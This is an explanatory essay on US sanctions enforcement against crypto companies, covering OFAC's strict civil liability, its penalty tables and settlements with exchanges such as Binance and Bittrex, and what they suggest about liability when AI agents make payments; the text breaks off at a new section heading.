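# What Crypto Sanctions Enforcement Shows About Accountability for AI Agent Developers

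## What are sanctions, and why is liability for breaking them strict?

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government places on dealings with foreign countries, organisations and people, usually to cut off their money or press them to change their behaviour. In the United States, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs and enforces them. Its targets include terrorist groups, drug traffickers, weapons proliferators and whole governments. OFAC relies on private firms to refuse to deal with these targets, and it can penalise a firm that fails to do so, even if the firm did not know whom it was dealing with.

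Since 2020 OFAC has enforced these rules against cryptocurrency companies, whose software handles most of their business without an employee reviewing each transaction. Those cases may offer clues about how the rules would apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, including making payments, without a person approving each step. By mid-2026 OFAC had brought no known case over a payment made by an AI agent.

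### What the rules forbid

Some sanctions apply to named people. OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals, the SDN list, held more than 9,000 names when OFAC issued its *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry* in 2021. US persons may not deal with anyone on the list, directly or indirectly, and must "block", or freeze, any property of a listed person that comes into their possession. The holder must deny everyone access to the property, report it to OFAC within ten business days, and report it again each year while it stays frozen. Any company in which blocked persons together own 50 percent or more is also blocked, even if it isn't on the list, and firms are responsible for finding this out.

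Other sanctions apply to places. Under a near-total embargo, US persons may not supply goods or services to a whole country or region, or buy from it, unless an exemption applies or OFAC grants a licence. In 2021 the embargoed places were Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and the Crimea region of Ukraine. OFAC removed its Syria regulations in 2025, according to *OFAC Compliance* (2026) by the law firm Friling Law. US companies may not provide most services, including online ones, to a shopkeeper in Tehran, even one who is not on any sanctions list. This is why OFAC advises crypto companies to block visitors whose IP addresses are in embargoed places.

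Most sanctions programmes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), a proposed rule from OFAC and FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, describes how the Act works. The President declares a national emergency over an extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The President usually delegates this work to the Treasury Secretary, who passes it to OFAC. A few programmes have a different legal basis, such as the Cuba programme, which rests on the older Trading with the Enemy Act.

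### Who has to obey

The rules bind all US persons: citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches. The Cuba, Iran and North Korea programmes also bind certain foreign companies that US persons own or control.

Foreigners outside those groups can still break the law by causing a US person to break it. Section 1705 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which sets IEEPA's penalties, makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions rule, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to "cause a violation". Congress added the prohibitions on conspiring and causing in 2007.

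In practice the link is often a dollar payment. A foreign company sends or receives dollars for business with an embargoed country, and the payment passes through an American bank, which cannot lawfully process it. The foreign company has then caused the bank to break the rules. In *U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2025), the law firm Morrison Foerster counted five settlements with non-US companies among OFAC's twelve public enforcement actions of 2024. One was with Mondo TV, an Italian animation company that outsourced work to a state-owned North Korean studio and paid for it through intermediaries with accounts at US banks. Those payments brought Mondo within OFAC's reach, and it settled for $538,000.

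The word "cause" matters to toolmakers because, on its face, it can cover someone who is not a party to the forbidden transaction. It is much less clear how far it applies to someone who only wrote the software.

### A penalty, a prosecution or a place on the list

The government has three tools here, and they need very different proof.

OFAC itself imposes civil penalties. Section 1705 allows a penalty on "any person who commits an unlawful act" and does not mention what that person knew or intended. This is strict liability, meaning that a person is liable whether or not they knew the act was forbidden. According to OFAC's 2021 guidance, in many cases a US person can be liable without having had reason to know of the violation. Many cases end in settlements over what OFAC calls "apparent violations", breaches that it alleges but no court has ruled on.

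The Department of Justice handles criminal charges, which require that the person acted "willfully". OFAC's Enforcement Guidelines describe wilfulness as deciding to act while knowing that the act would violate US law. Someone who sends a forbidden payment by mistake may owe a civil penalty but has committed no crime, while someone who knows the rule and sends the payment anyway faces up to twenty years in prison. The criminal provision also covers people who aid or abet a violation. OFAC may refer a case to prosecutors and still penalise the same conduct itself. Prosecutors have charged some developers of crypto software over what their users did.

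Designation, which means putting someone on the SDN list, is different because it doesn't require a violation by the target, who is often a foreigner with no duty to obey US sanctions. OFAC designates people for what they do or whom they support. In September 2021 it designated a Russian crypto exchange after finding that more than 40 percent of the exchange's known transaction history involved illicit actors, and that the exchange had handled proceeds from at least eight strains of ransomware. In January 2026 it designated exchanges registered in the United Kingdom, as Connor, McAllister and colleagues report in *Sanctions 2026*. It has also designated mixers, services that pool many users' crypto so that deposits are hard to match to withdrawals.

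Designating someone under sanctions law changes everyone else's duties without fining anyone, so a customer who was legal to serve on Monday can be illegal to serve on Tuesday.

### Why ignorance is no defence

SkyGeek, a New York supplier of aircraft parts, paid $22,172 in 2024 over its dealings with two sanctioned customers in the United Arab Emirates. Morrison Foerster recounts that the company screened both against sanctions data when it first took them on, and that OFAC sanctioned them later. SkyGeek had no practice of checking approved customers again, and over about two months it made four shipments to them and attempted two refunds.

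A company that checked only once can still be penalised, most plainly because Congress wrote "willfully" into the criminal paragraph of section 1705 and left it out of the civil one. The policy reasons take more piecing together. OFAC gave some of them in *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009), where it answered comments from banks and trade groups about how severely to punish violations, not whether liability should be strict. One commenter asked OFAC to stop considering whether a violator had "reason to know" about the conduct. OFAC refused because the change would invite firms "to act with willful blindness". Another wanted the response to depend only on culpability, and OFAC replied that enforcement also exists to raise awareness and deter future violations. When banks asked it to give more weight to fault and compliance and less to harm, OFAC answered that harm to the goals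 of the sanctions was just as relevant.

The same reasoning supports strict liability, although OFAC did not say so. Money that reaches a weapons buyer does the same damage whether or not the bank knew. If banks were liable only for violations they knew about, the easiest way to avoid liability would be to check as little as possible.

One objection to strict liability is that penalising a violation no reasonable care would have caught deters nothing and only punishes bad luck. OFAC addresses this through its discretion over enforcement. It can close a case with no action or send a cautionary letter, and under its guidelines it weighs wilfulness, awareness, harm, the size of the business and the quality of its precautions before deciding on a penalty. Morrison Foerster observes that OFAC aims its public enforcement at those who do not make adequate efforts to comply. The violator's state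 of mind therefore affects OFAC's response even though it is irrelevant to liability, and in practice this looks closer to a rule against carelessness than the phrase "strict liability" suggests. But a careful firm still depends on OFAC's judgement, because care is not a complete defence, and in 2009 OFAC declined to create an internal appeal against its decisions.

Another exchange from 2009 is relevant to machines that act for a company. A commenter asked OFAC to promise not to attribute the acts of "rogue employees" to an organisation with a reasonable compliance programme. OFAC refused, saying that attribution would depend on the employee's position, the nature and length of the conduct, who else knew or should have known, and whether the firm had a programme meant to catch such conduct.

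Sanctions rules generally do not include a list of compulsory precautions. *A Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* (2019) acknowledges that OFAC's regulations "do not require a formal" sanctions compliance programme, but adds that OFAC has frequently treated the lack of one as an aggravating factor. It recommends management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training, and leaves the details to each firm. Lacking a programme is therefore not itself a violation, but it can increase the penalty if a violation occurs.

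Issuers of payment stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that hold a steady value, usually one dollar, are set to become an exception. The GENIUS Act of 2025 requires them to maintain an effective sanctions programme, and in April 2026 FinCEN and OFAC proposed the rule that would put this into effect. According to the law firm Sidley, this would be the first time OFAC's regulations made such a programme compulsory and penalised its absence.

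On 24 April 2024, Congress extended the limitation period for civil and criminal sanctions cases from five years to ten. OFAC's *Guidance on Extension of Statute of Limitations* (2024) explains that the longer period applies to any violation that was still open to enforcement on that day, which means violations after 24 April 2019. A forbidden payment in December 2026 could therefore bring a penalty in late 2036.

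### Wallets, keys and addresses

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together without a bank. Each entry records that some amount moved from one address to another. An address is a string of letters and digits that works like an account number, except that anyone can create as many as they like and none of them carries a name. Each address has a private key, a long secret number that the holder uses to sign transactions digitally. The network accepts any transaction with a valid signature, so anyone who has the key can spend the money. The network cannot check who signed or why, and usually nobody can reverse the payment.

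A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs with them. Some wallet companies hold their customers' keys, so they can refuse a payment or freeze funds much as a bank can. Users of a non-custodial wallet hold their own keys, and the wallet's maker never has their money. An exchange is a business where people trade one cryptocurrency for another or for ordinary currency, and it usually holds its customers' crypto while they trade.

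In 2018 OFAC began adding known crypto addresses to the entries of people on the SDN list, so a company can check an address before it pays. But a payment to an unlisted address is also prohibited if a listed person owns the address, and a listed person can create a new one in seconds. OFAC therefore suggests that companies also look at unlisted addresses that share a wallet with a listed one, and that they review past transactions whenever it lists a new address. Companies can do this because the ledger is public and permanent, which also lets investigators find a prohibited payment years later.

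### Agents that can pay

An AI agent typically consists of a language model running in a loop. A person sets a goal, and the model picks an action, such as opening a web page or running some code. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next action. The developer is whoever builds the model or the agent software, and the deployer is whoever uses the agent, for itself or its customers. One company can be both, but often one firm trains the model, another builds it into an agent, a third hosts the agent, and a small business deploys it.

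An agent can spend money once someone connects it to a means of payment. With crypto, this usually involves a signing layer, which holds the keys and authorises each payment the agent proposes. The deployer may run this layer, or a wallet company may provide it as a service. The layer can sign whatever it receives, or it can enforce a spending limit or check each address against sanctions data before signing.

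Suppose an American shop tells its agent to buy product photographs for under $200. The agent finds a seller, copies a crypto address from the seller's page and proposes a payment. The amount is within the limit, so the signing layer signs the payment, and the money is gone within a minute. The address belongs to someone on the SDN list. Nobody at the shop saw the address, the developer didn't know about the purchase, and the wallet company saw only a small, ordinary request.

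Strict liability means that the shop's ignorance would not protect it from a civil penalty. It does not determine whether the developer or the wallet company would also be liable, or what would change if the shopkeeper had known who the seller was and sent the agent anyway. Who is responsible when a tool breaks the law, or when someone uses it to do so?

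## How does OFAC decide what a violation costs?

The shop whose agent paid a listed seller owes nothing until OFAC decides how to respond to the payment. OFAC adopted its Enforcement Guidelines for these decisions in November 2009, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the current text. OFAC first decides whether a case calls for a penalty. If it does, OFAC counts the violations, determines whether they were egregious and whether the violator reported them, takes a starting amount from a two-by-two table, and adjusts that amount for eleven "General Factors".

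Instead of imposing a penalty, OFAC can close the case, send a cautionary letter, or issue a Finding of Violation, which formally records that someone broke the rules but carries no fine. It can also revoke a licence or order the conduct to stop.

### Counting the violations

The maximum penalty applies to each violation, so the number of violations can matter more than the amount of money involved. OFAC's Guidelines do not define a single violation, but the schedule of starting amounts applies to each transaction, and OFAC counts violations that way in practice. In a settlement with the wallet company Exodus, OFAC (2025) counted 254 apparent violations, one for each time staff helped users in Iran, although the staff were giving technical support and not sending money.

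OFAC also assigns a value to each violation. For a payment to a blocked person, this is generally the amount of the payment. If a transaction has no obvious price, OFAC may use the market value of the service, the benefit to the sanctioned party or the violator's gain. If there are too many transactions to value one by one, it may estimate the total.

### Was the case egregious?

OFAC's Director or Deputy Director decides whether a case is egregious, meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The General Factors that count most are wilfulness or recklessness and awareness of the conduct. Harm to the goals of the sanctions and the violator's characteristics, such as its size and commercial experience, also carry substantial weight.

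Recklessness includes failing to take even minimal care or going ahead despite warning signs. OFAC also considers whether anyone tried to hide the conduct and whether it formed a pattern. To judge awareness, it looks mainly at whether a company's managers and supervisors knew, or had reason to know, of the conduct.

One of OFAC's questions about awareness suits AI agents well, though it predates them. If managers did not know about the conduct, OFAC asks whether the company designed a business process to keep them from knowing, or whether a process with a legitimate purpose made it hard to know. An ordinary purchasing agent looks like the second kind of process. A deployer that switched off address screening because the alerts slowed its agent down would have a much harder time arguing that its process was of this kind. This interpretation rests only on the question's wording, because OFAC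 has not applied the question to an agent in any known case.

### Did the violator report it first?

A voluntary self-disclosure must reach OFAC before or at the same time as OFAC or any other government agency discovers the violation or a substantially similar one. The violator must also send a report detailed enough for OFAC to understand what happened, with the disclosure or within a reasonable time afterward.

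OFAC gives a company no credit for self-disclosure if the company is answering a subpoena, if its report is misleading or materially incomplete, or if an employee reported without senior management's authorization. The company also gets no credit if another firm, such as a bank, blocked or rejected the payment and had to report it, even if the company didn't know about that report.

Deployers that keep checking their agents' past payments against newly listed addresses have an advantage, because a deployer loses the credit for voluntary self-disclosure if an investigator finds the payment first.

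### The starting amount

Under IEEPA, the law behind most sanctions programmes, the maximum civil penalty per violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised the fixed figure from $368,136. It would normally have risen again in 2026, but the calculation requires October 2025 inflation data, which is missing because of a government shutdown. The White House budget director told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

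In September 2026, OFAC began gathering the penalty procedures scattered across its regulations into one new part, according to the announcement quoted in Mr. Sanctions' blog post *September 24, 2026* (2026). The change left the Guidelines and the $377,700 maximum penalty in place, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Burning Question* (2026), a summary the blog had the AI model Claude write.

The starting amount for each violation depends on the answers to the last two questions:

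| | Self-disclosed | Not self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-egregious** | Half the transaction value, up to $188,850 | The schedule amount, up to $377,700 |
| **Egregious** | Half the statutory maximum | The full statutory maximum |

The schedule amount rises with the size of the transaction:

| Value of the transaction | Schedule amount |
|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,000 to under $10,000 | $10,000 |
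| $10,000 to under $25,000 | $25,000 |
| $25,000 to under $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $50,000 to under $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 to under $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 or more | $377,700 |

Small transactions have the highest schedule amounts relative to their value. A $40 payment has a schedule amount of $1,000, which is 25 times its value, while a $150,000 payment has a schedule amount of $200,000, which is a third more than its value.

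Self-disclosure therefore often cuts the starting penalty by more than half. A non-egregious payment of $5,000 has a starting penalty of $10,000 if undisclosed, but this falls to $2,500 if the company discloses it, a reduction of three quarters.

### Three hundred payments of $40

Suppose a company's agent buys data in small batches and pays for each as it arrives. Over a month it makes 300 payments of $40 to a wallet belonging to someone on the SDN list, $12,000 in all. The table compares these payments with a single $12,000 payment to the same wallet.

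| Starting penalty | 300 payments of $40 | One payment of $12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-egregious, disclosed | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Non-egregious, undisclosed | $300,000 | $25,000 |
| Egregious, disclosed | $56,655,000 | $188,850 |
| Egregious, undisclosed | $113,310,000 | $377,700 |

The blocked person receives $12,000 either way. If the company reports a non-egregious violation, splitting the payment doesn't change the starting penalty, because half of each small payment adds up to half of the total. If the company doesn't report it, splitting makes the starting penalty 12 times as high. In an egregious case, splitting makes it 300 times as high. If the $12,000 were split into 12,000 payments of $1, the starting penalty for an undisclosed, non-egregious case would be $12 million.

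An employee who wanted $12,000 of data would probably have paid one invoice. An agent has no reason to combine its payments unless told to, and paying per request can be the natural way for software to buy from other software. Counting violations by transaction can therefore lead to much larger penalties for an agent's purchases than for a person's, even when the agent does no more harm.

The penalty also depends on who owns the wallet. The Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, a separate law aimed at drug traffickers, has a maximum penalty of $1,876,699 per violation. If OFAC brought the case under that Act, the penalty for the same 300 payments would start at about $563 million in the worst category.

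Liability is strict in all four rows, but the size of the penalty depends mostly on fault. A finding that the 300 payments were egregious multiplies the starting penalty by nearly 378 in undisclosed cases and by more than 9,000 in disclosed ones. Self-disclosure also matters a great deal, but it only halves the starting penalty in an egregious case.

### Adjusting the amount

OFAC then raises or lowers the starting amount according to the General Factors. Besides the four that bear most on egregiousness, they cover:

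- the company's compliance programme when the violation happened;
- what it did to fix the problem;
- its cooperation with OFAC;
- whether the violation came soon after a change in the rules or a new listing;
- action by other agencies over the same conduct;
- the likely effect on future compliance, including by other firms in the industry;
- anything else relevant to a proportionate response.

OFAC assigns percentages to only two reductions. Substantial cooperation without self-disclosure generally takes 25 to 40 percent off the starting amount. A first violation generally takes off up to 25 percent, if the company has had no penalty notice or Finding of Violation in the previous five years. For this purpose, OFAC treats a group of similar violations in one notice as a single violation. The 300 payments would therefore count as 300 violations in setting the starting amount, but as one in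 deciding whether the company was a first offender.

If OFAC applied both reductions in full to the $300,000 starting amount, $105,000 would remain. It could reduce this further because $12,000 is a small benefit to the blocked person. OFAC also compares violations with a company's total volume of transactions, and 300 payments are a tiny share of everything the agent handled. A penalty of $113 million for $12,000 of payments would be hard to reconcile with OFAC's stated aim of a proportionate response. But a company cannot be sure how much OFAC will reduce the penalty, and negotiations start from the high number.

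In February 2026, OFAC settled a case for half the maximum penalty, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a law firm's update. An unnamed US person had provided executive and board services to four Syrian real estate companies between 2018 and 2021. OFAC called the case egregious and found no voluntary self-disclosure, so it started at the maximum of $7,554,000, or $377,700 for each of 20 violations. The person paid $3,777,000. OFAC used the 2025 maximum per violation even though the conduct had ended years earlier, so a company cannot assume that the maximum in force on the day of a payment will apply.

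Cooperation also requires records. OFAC can impose a penalty of up to $29,150 for ignoring a demand for information, or up to $72,876 if the transactions exceed $500,000, and may impose it again for each month of delay. The penalty for failing to keep required records is up to $73,011. A deployer that cannot reconstruct what its agent paid, and to whom, could face these penalties on top of any for the payments themselves.

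### What a compliance programme is worth

OFAC's 2019 framework explains what the agency looks for under the compliance factor. A programme that was effective when the violation happened may reduce the penalty, and in appropriate cases OFAC may also consider it when deciding whether the case was egregious. In the 300-payment example, that decision makes a difference of more than $113 million, far more than any percentage reduction.

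The five components that OFAC recommends involve the following:

1. **Management commitment.** Senior managers approve the programme, appoint a sanctions officer, and give compliance staff enough money and authority to do their work.
2. **Risk assessment.** The company works out where it could meet a sanctioned party, looking at its customers, suppliers, intermediaries, products and locations, and updates this as it learns of failures.
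3. **Internal controls.** Written procedures and software identify forbidden transactions, stop them, pass them to the right people and keep a record. The controls must keep up with changes to the SDN list.
4. **Testing and auditing.** People independent of the work check whether the controls operate as designed, and the company fixes what they find.
5. **Training.** Staff receive training suited to their jobs at least once a year.

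OFAC wrote these components for organisations in which people make decisions and software assists them. A company whose agent chooses suppliers has to rely mostly on the third and fourth, because an annual training session has no effect on the agent. OFAC also advises companies to choose and calibrate compliance software to fit their own risks, then test it routinely, and this advice carries over easily to agents. When OFAC settles a case, it also decides which of these components the company must add to its programme.

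### What a settlement is worth as precedent

A contested case begins with a Pre-Penalty Notice, which lists the alleged violations, the most relevant factors, and the maximum and proposed penalties. The company generally has 30 days to reply. OFAC must send a revised notice if it wants to raise the proposed penalty by more than 10 percent or add violations. If it still believes a penalty is due, it issues a Penalty Notice, which is a final decision that a violation occurred. According to Mr. Sanctions, a company that wants to challenge a notice under IEEPA must go to a federal district court.

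A settlement ends this process, but under the Guidelines it "does not constitute a final agency determination that a violation has occurred". The published facts are therefore OFAC's account, and no court has examined the evidence or OFAC's reading of the law. Companies have good reason to settle. The Syrian case settled for half the maximum penalty, and a company that fights a similar case risks the full maximum plus years of legal fees.

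Settlements are still good evidence of how OFAC behaves. It publishes them partly to influence other firms, and its 2019 framework advises companies to study them when reviewing their own programmes. They are weaker evidence of how often a lapse leads to a penalty, because OFAC commits to publishing penalties and settlements, but not the cases it closes privately. They also provide little evidence of how much each factor affects the amount. In the Exodus release, OFAC listed the aggravating and mitigating factors and gave the starting and final amounts, but did not say how much any one factor had changed the total.

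They are even weaker as statements of law. OFAC treated each of Exodus's 254 acts of customer support as an apparent violation, and Exodus paid. Another company that gave the same help could still ask a court to rule that the help was lawful, or that 254 answers to users did not amount to 254 violations.

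## What were crypto exchanges penalised for?

Between February 2021 and September 2025, OFAC settled with six crypto exchanges and BitPay, a crypto payment processor, over about 1.87 million alleged violations. The seven companies agreed to pay just over $1 billion, and Binance owed more than 96 percent of that. Most of the alleged violations involved embargoed places, not people on the SDN list. The companies' websites served customers around the world, including some in Iran, Crimea, Cuba and other embargoed places.

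| Company | Year | Apparent violations | Settlement | Settlement per violation | Egregious | Self-disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitPay | 2021 | 2,102 | $507,375 | $241 | No | No |
| Bittrex | 2022 | 116,421 | $24,280,829 | $209 | No | No |
| Kraken | 2022 | 826 | $362,159 | $438 | No | Yes |
| Poloniex | 2023 | 65,942 | $7,591,630 | $115 | No | No |
| Binance | 2023 | 1,667,153 | $968,618,825 | $581 | Yes | No |
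| CoinList | 2023 | 989 | $1,207,830 | $1,221 | No | No |
| ShapeShift | 2025 | 17,183 | $750,000 | $44 | No | No |

There is no known settlement with a crypto exchange from 2026. The nearest case is TradeStation, an online broker that agreed in March to pay $1,110,661 over 481 apparent violations involving people in Iran, Syria and Crimea. In its *Settlement Agreement* (2026), OFAC found the case non-egregious and self-disclosed.

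### Data the companies already had

All seven companies held data showing where these customers were. Binance's managers knew about the customers and kept them anyway. The other six did not check the data or checked only part of it.

BitPay takes crypto from a merchant's buyers, converts it into ordinary money and pays the merchant. OFAC (2021) found that BitPay screened the merchants but not their buyers. Yet it sometimes received the buyers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and from November 2017 it also collected their IP addresses. Over about five years, buyers in embargoed places spent roughly $129,000 through BitPay.

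ShapeShift had no sanctions compliance programme until OFAC sent it a subpoena. According to OFAC (2025), the company conceded that IP addresses were its only sign of where customers were, and it did not check them. ShapeShift was incorporated in Switzerland, but OFAC treated it as a US person because it ran its business from Denver. One fact OFAC cited was that engineers in the United States wrote and maintained the code that carried out the trades.

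Poloniex began checking new customers' details in May 2015 but did not check those of existing customers, so people who had already given an address in an embargoed place could generally keep trading. OFAC (2023) attributed all 65,942 apparent violations to 232 customers.

Kraken screened its customers every day but checked their IP addresses only when they opened an account. Some customers signed up outside Iran and later traded from IP addresses there. Kraken found and reported the problem, and OFAC (2022) faulted it for not applying its location checks to later transactions.

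CoinList had the most careful controls of the six. It screened customers against sanctions lists, used software to trace crypto on the blockchain, and held each order while it looked for suspicious activity. By spring 2021 it also had an automated check meant to reject applicants from embargoed places. But the check let through 89 customers whose addresses named Crimea or a city in it, nearly all of whom had given "Russia" as their country of residence. OFAC (2023) explained that the software did not recognise that an address was in Crimea when the customer had entered "Russia" as the country.

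BitGo, a wallet company that settled in 2020, made a similar mistake. It logged IP addresses for security but never used them for sanctions screening.

This pattern may look more consistent than it is, because OFAC identified these customers largely from the companies' own records, such as IP addresses and sign-up forms. Those records would contain little to identify a customer who hid his location and gave a false address. The cases therefore show how OFAC treats a company that ignored its data, but provide much less evidence of how it would treat one that used all its data and was still deceived.

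### Bittrex: checking names but not places

Bittrex, an exchange near Seattle, opened in March 2014. By August 2015 its written policies showed that it knew about the embargoes. In February 2016 it hired a vendor to screen transactions. According to OFAC (2022), the vendor compared them with the SDN list and other lists of names but did not check whether customers were in embargoed places until October 2017.

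This kind of check cannot find an ordinary customer in Iran, because he is not on any list. Bittrex could have found him from the IP addresses and home addresses it held, and some customers had shown an Iranian passport or stated at sign-up that they were in Iran. Bittrex let 1,730 such accounts make transactions worth about $263 million, and about 81 percent of the apparent violations concerned Iran.

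Bittrex realised what the vendor was missing only after OFAC subpoenaed the exchange in October 2017. It then restricted the accounts and began screening by location. These and other measures substantially reduced the violations, which is good evidence that using the location data earlier would have prevented most of them.

OFAC found that Bittrex had reason to know where these customers were, but it did not call the case egregious. It noted that Bittrex was small and new at the time and had acted quickly once it learned of the problem.

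OFAC held Bittrex responsible for the gap in its screening and did not name the vendor. It also did not say whether the vendor had failed to provide screening it had promised or Bittrex had never asked for it. Its lesson for other companies was to make sure a screening provider's service matches their risks. A business that buys a screening tool for its AI agent should likewise expect to be held responsible for gaps in the screening.

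### Binance: managers who knew

Binance, a Cayman Islands company, was the world's largest crypto exchange by early 2018. Its software, called a matching engine, paired buy and sell orders by price and time alone. It had no controls to stop a user in the United States from trading with one in Iran. In such a trade, the US user unknowingly took part in a forbidden transaction, and OFAC (2023) alleged that Binance had caused the violation. OFAC also alleged that Binance had supplied services from the United States to embargoed places.

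Nobody at Binance picked these trades. OFAC argued that Binance acted knowingly because its managers knew both groups were on the platform, knew the engine could match them, and let it run. It also argued that such matches were inevitable at Binance's trading volumes.

Internal messages made this easy to show. In September 2018, the chief compliance officer told his deputy that Binance was serving users from sanctioned countries, though not publicly, and that the chief executive knew and allowed it. The same month, the deputy wrote that the chief executive "keeps saying that compliance is here to make Binance APPEAR compliant". A few months earlier, the compliance chief had falsely assured a financial institution that Binance blocked IP addresses from sanctioned countries.

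In 2019 an engineer repeatedly warned the operations manager that these users were still on the platform. The engineer later pointed out that people who had failed the identity check could trade by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location. Binance also let people trade from an IP address in an embargoed place if they had submitted identity documents from somewhere else.

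That year Binance launched a separate exchange for Americans, which could have solved the problem by keeping them apart from everyone else. But it kept some of its largest American traders on the main platform because their trading brought in revenue. While planning how to block American IP addresses, the chief executive wanted a notice worded to hint that users could get around the block with a VPN.

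OFAC called Binance's conduct egregious and said it is "no defense that an algorithm or other 'autonomous' system" carried out the forbidden transactions. It also said that companies are responsible for "the technologies they employ". OFAC was writing about a simple matching engine, and a statement in a settlement release does not bind a court. But the statement fits the strict liability rule, and it is the clearest sign of how OFAC would respond to a company that blamed its AI agent.

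Binance both built and ran its engine, so OFAC did not have to decide who is responsible when one firm builds a system and another uses it. OFAC's reasoning about knowledge applies more directly to AI agents. If a deployer knows its agent will eventually pay people in embargoed places and leaves it running, OFAC could find the violations egregious even if the deployer did not know about any particular payment.

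### The plea and the pardon

OFAC's settlement was part of a larger resolution in November 2023, in which Binance pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. FinCEN imposed a $3.4 billion penalty and a five-year monitor, and required Binance to leave the United States completely. Binance could meet $898.6 million of what it owed OFAC by paying the Department of Justice, leaving $70 million owed to OFAC.

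Binance's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty. He admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Binance and founder Changpeng Zhao plead guilty*. He agreed to pay a $50 million fine and step down. According to FindKnowDo's *Binance Settles Multiple Enforcement Actions*, the former compliance chief agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. OFAC settled only with the company.

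A judge sentenced Zhao to four months in prison in April 2024, and President Trump pardoned him in October 2025. The pardon covered Zhao's conviction but not Binance's settlement with OFAC, which lets OFAC seek a further penalty, up to the statutory maximum, if Binance materially breaches its commitments. Senate Democrats led by Adam Schiff have since pressed the Treasury and the Department of Justice about their oversight of Binance, after reports that it had facilitated Iranian sanctions evasion, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

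The pardon makes the Binance case a less reliable guide to how harshly the government will treat executives. Enforcement also shrank in 2025. Paul, Weiss' *Economic Sanction and Anti-Money Laundering Developments*, a law firm's review, puts that year's federal and state penalties and seizures for money laundering and sanctions violations at about $940 million, down from $3.55 billion in 2024. But OFAC was still pursuing crypto companies. A month before the pardon, it settled with ShapeShift over trades from 2016 to 2018.

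### Why the price of a violation varied

OFAC called only Binance's conduct egregious, yet Binance paid less than half as much per violation as CoinList, whose software misread an address form. The table shows how this happened.

| Company | Average transaction | Starting penalty per violation | Share of starting penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitPay | $61 | $1,073 | 22.5% |
| Bittrex | $2,263 | $4,171 | 5% |
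| Kraken | $2,035 | $1,017 | 43% |
| Poloniex | $233 | $1,505 | 7.7% |
| Binance | $424 | about $355,000 | 0.16% |
| CoinList | $1,266 | $3,131 | 39% |
| ShapeShift | $732 | $2,300 | 1.9% |

The starting penalties follow the rules closely. Binance's was the statutory maximum, $592 billion in total, because its case was egregious and it had not reported its violations. Kraken and Bittrex handled transactions of similar size, but Kraken's starting penalty per violation was about a quarter of Bittrex's because Kraken had reported its own violations. The payments BitPay processed were so small that most had a starting penalty of $1,000 each, and BitPay paid almost four times as much as the buyers had spent.

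The reductions are harder to explain because OFAC does not publish how it calculates them. Bittrex paid exactly 5 percent of its starting penalty, BitPay exactly 22.5 percent and CoinList exactly 39 percent, so OFAC probably chooses a percentage after weighing the General Factors.

The three companies with the fewest violations paid between 22 and 43 percent of their starting penalties, while the other four, with more than 17,000 violations each, paid less than 8 percent. OFAC seems to discount heavily when a large number of transactions makes the starting penalty very large. In Binance's case, OFAC cited the need for a proportionate response and noted that the forbidden trades were less than 0.0028 percent of the exchange's trading volume. Binance had earned a few hundred thousand dollars from those trades, so even after the discount its penalty was thousands of times what it had made.

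The Poloniex case is the best guide to how OFAC might treat an agent that makes 300 payments of $40. OFAC noted that Poloniex's order processing produced many very small transactions, some for less than $1. It still counted each one as a violation, but it treated their small size as a mitigating factor and cut the starting penalty from $99 million to $7.6 million, about half the value of the transactions. An agent's deployer could reasonably hope for similar treatment but would have no right to it.

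Penalties also depend on a company's finances. ShapeShift paid $44 per violation, mostly because it had closed and had little money left. OFAC suspended $300,000 of CoinList's settlement on condition that it keep its compliance commitments, and let it spend another $300,000 of the settlement on better controls. CoinList initially had to pay only about half of the total.

### OFAC's 2021 guidance

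In October 2021, after settling with BitGo and BitPay, OFAC issued guidance for the crypto industry that used both cases as examples. It called BitGo's mistake a failure to use "double-duty data", meaning information collected for one purpose that a company could also use to screen for sanctions. Following the same idea, OFAC's main advice on location was that companies should consider all the location data they have, including data from invoices and email addresses, even if they collected it for security or billing.

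The guidance also covers ways customers get past simple checks. OFAC suggests looking for IP addresses that belong to known VPNs and for improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan. It recommends software that recognises alternative spellings, such as "Krimea". It also advises companies to think about sanctions while they are still testing a product, because many crypto companies had added controls months or years after they opened.

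None of this is compulsory, and OFAC does not require any particular software. In later cases, OFAC cited the guidance in its lessons for other companies but did not list failure to follow it as an aggravating factor. That was fair, since most of the conduct happened before the guidance came out in October 2021. ShapeShift's last apparent violation was three years earlier.

CoinList is the clearest exception. The guidance described checking customers' details against a list of keywords for the cities and regions of an embargoed place, which would probably have identified CoinList's customers in Crimea. But CoinList kept processing their transactions until May 2022, seven months after the guidance came out. It added a filter for Crimean cities as part of its response to the case.

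In its later CoinList and ShapeShift releases, OFAC told companies in "emerging technologies" as well as crypto to consider sanctions during development and testing. It did not define the term, but companies that build AI agents would have trouble arguing that it does not cover them.

### Control and information

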